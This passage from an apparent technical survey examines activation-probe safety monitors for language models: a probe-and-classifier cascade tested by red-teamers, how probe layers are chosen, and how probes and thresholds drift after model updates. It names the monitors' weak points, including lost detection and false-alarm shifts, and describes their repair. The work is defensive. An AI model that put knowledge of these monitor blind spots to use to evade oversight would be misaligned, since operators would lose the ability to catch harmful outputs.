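The final system, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

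The paper compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. However, its own measurements give 0.073% for that older design and 0.036% for an earlier two-stage system without a probe. The gain in compute is clearer. The new system adds 3.5% as much compute as the older design, compared with 28% for the two-stage system.

### A layer sweep in practice

Many monitors still read a single layer, as Kramár and colleagues do in Gemini. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) document in *TRACE* how they chose their layer. TRACE tracks the risk that a response will be harmful as the model writes it, and can edit hidden states to steer the response away from harm.

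For each of three models, one study took between 3,000 and 4,000 harmful responses and as many safe ones from the WildGuard dataset. It trained a logistic regression probe at every layer except the last few, using the hidden state at the final token of the response. It then scored each layer by five-fold cross-validation and selected the one with the highest mean accuracy, choosing the earlier layer in a tie.

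| Model | Chosen layer | Accuracy on WildGuard | Accuracy on S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 84.0% | 91.4% |
| InternLM3-8B | 34 | 86.2% | 91.2% |

The layers were chosen without using S-Eval, a second collection. Their scores on S-Eval show that they also work on other data, but not that they are the best layers for it. When Garg and colleagues repeated the sweep for Qwen and Llama with longer responses and three random splits, the chosen layers scored within 0.25 points of the best. The choice is reasonably stable, but other layers would probably have done about as well.

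The sweep differs from the selection rule in three ways. It ranks layers by accuracy rather than by detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, and its five parts all come from the same collection. It also tests a linear probe on the last token of a finished response, while TRACE applies a recurrent network to every token, so the best layer for the probe may not be the best for TRACE.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar sweep over 32 layers. It picks the layer where a difference-of-means probe has the highest cross-validated AUC, choosing the earliest if layers tie, and keeps paired examples in the same part of the cross-validation split. Both procedures would follow the rule with two small changes. Each part would be a whole collection instead of a random fifth of the data, and the score would be the share of harmful examples caught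 at the allowed false-alarm rate.

### What an earlier layer saves in time

A monitor at layer 16 of a 32-layer model produces its score about halfway through a forward pass, the computation that runs the input through all the model's layers. The time this saves depends on what the pass is processing.

If a model needs ten seconds to process a very long prompt, a monitor at layer 16, halfway through the model, could stop a harmful request about five seconds earlier than one at the last layer. If the server processes the prompt in pieces, the saving shrinks to half the time needed to process the last piece. Either way, the monitor saves little compute, because only flagged requests stop early. Stopping 1% of prompts halfway through saves 0.5% of the compute used to process prompts.

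The model runs a separate forward pass for each token of its answer. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds, and reading layer 16 brings the monitor's decision forward by 10 milliseconds. This saving doesn't accumulate, because the monitor stops an answer only once.

The number of tokens a monitor needs before it raises a flag matters much more. On WildGuard responses by InternLM, TRACE first flagged harmful responses after a median of 17.0% of their length, compared with 10.8% for an older detector called Kelp. In a 1,000-token answer, that difference is 62 tokens, or 1.2 seconds at the same speed. Kelp flagged harm earlier but caught fewer harmful responses than TRACE (82.4% against 87.0%). It also raised fewer false alarms (6.7% against 8.1%). An operator would lose very little time by choosing a later layer if it recognised harm even one token sooner.

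### Checking the layers again after an update

A probe trained on one version of a model can perform worse after the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes at six layers of two models, then applied them unchanged after various updates. The probes targeted harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private data, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and in 54% of cases with QLoRA, which does the same on a model with compressed weights. Compression alone caused such a drop in only 1% to 3% of cases.

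The concepts mostly remained readable after fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the concepts' directions. Large drops were most common for probes that detect private data (57% of cases) and least common for those that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones (8%).

A monitor's threshold can become wrong even when its AUC is stable, because AUC measures only how well the monitor ranks inputs. Shire and Kim kept the probe and its 1% threshold fixed through 16 public model updates, and tested two of the updates on a second dataset. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

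The largest rise in the false-alarm rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the probe moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions. In the worked example, the higher rate would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 9,990. Missed harmful prompts are harder to notice than false alarms. Between two later versions of the same model, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%.

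Shifting all scores equally is enough to cause this. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 leaves the ranking unchanged, but 15% of harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed as well.

The monitor can be repaired without new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine tests they report. Duan fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, using unlabelled prompts that had passed through both models. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUC or exceeding an AUC of 0.70.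 In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of such a map preserved the AUC but always left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5, so the threshold needs checking even after this repair.

A new threshold can't fix a probe whose direction no longer separates the classes, so the operator also has to rescore stored harmful prompts and, if detection has dropped, retrain the probe. Repeating the layer sweep then takes little extra compute, because one run of the model produces the hidden states for every layer. The choice of layer is worth rechecking because Duan found the largest losses from QLoRA around the middle layers, where Stacey and colleagues got the best results on unfamiliar data. A layer that works well on new prompts may therefore be among the most affected when the weights change.
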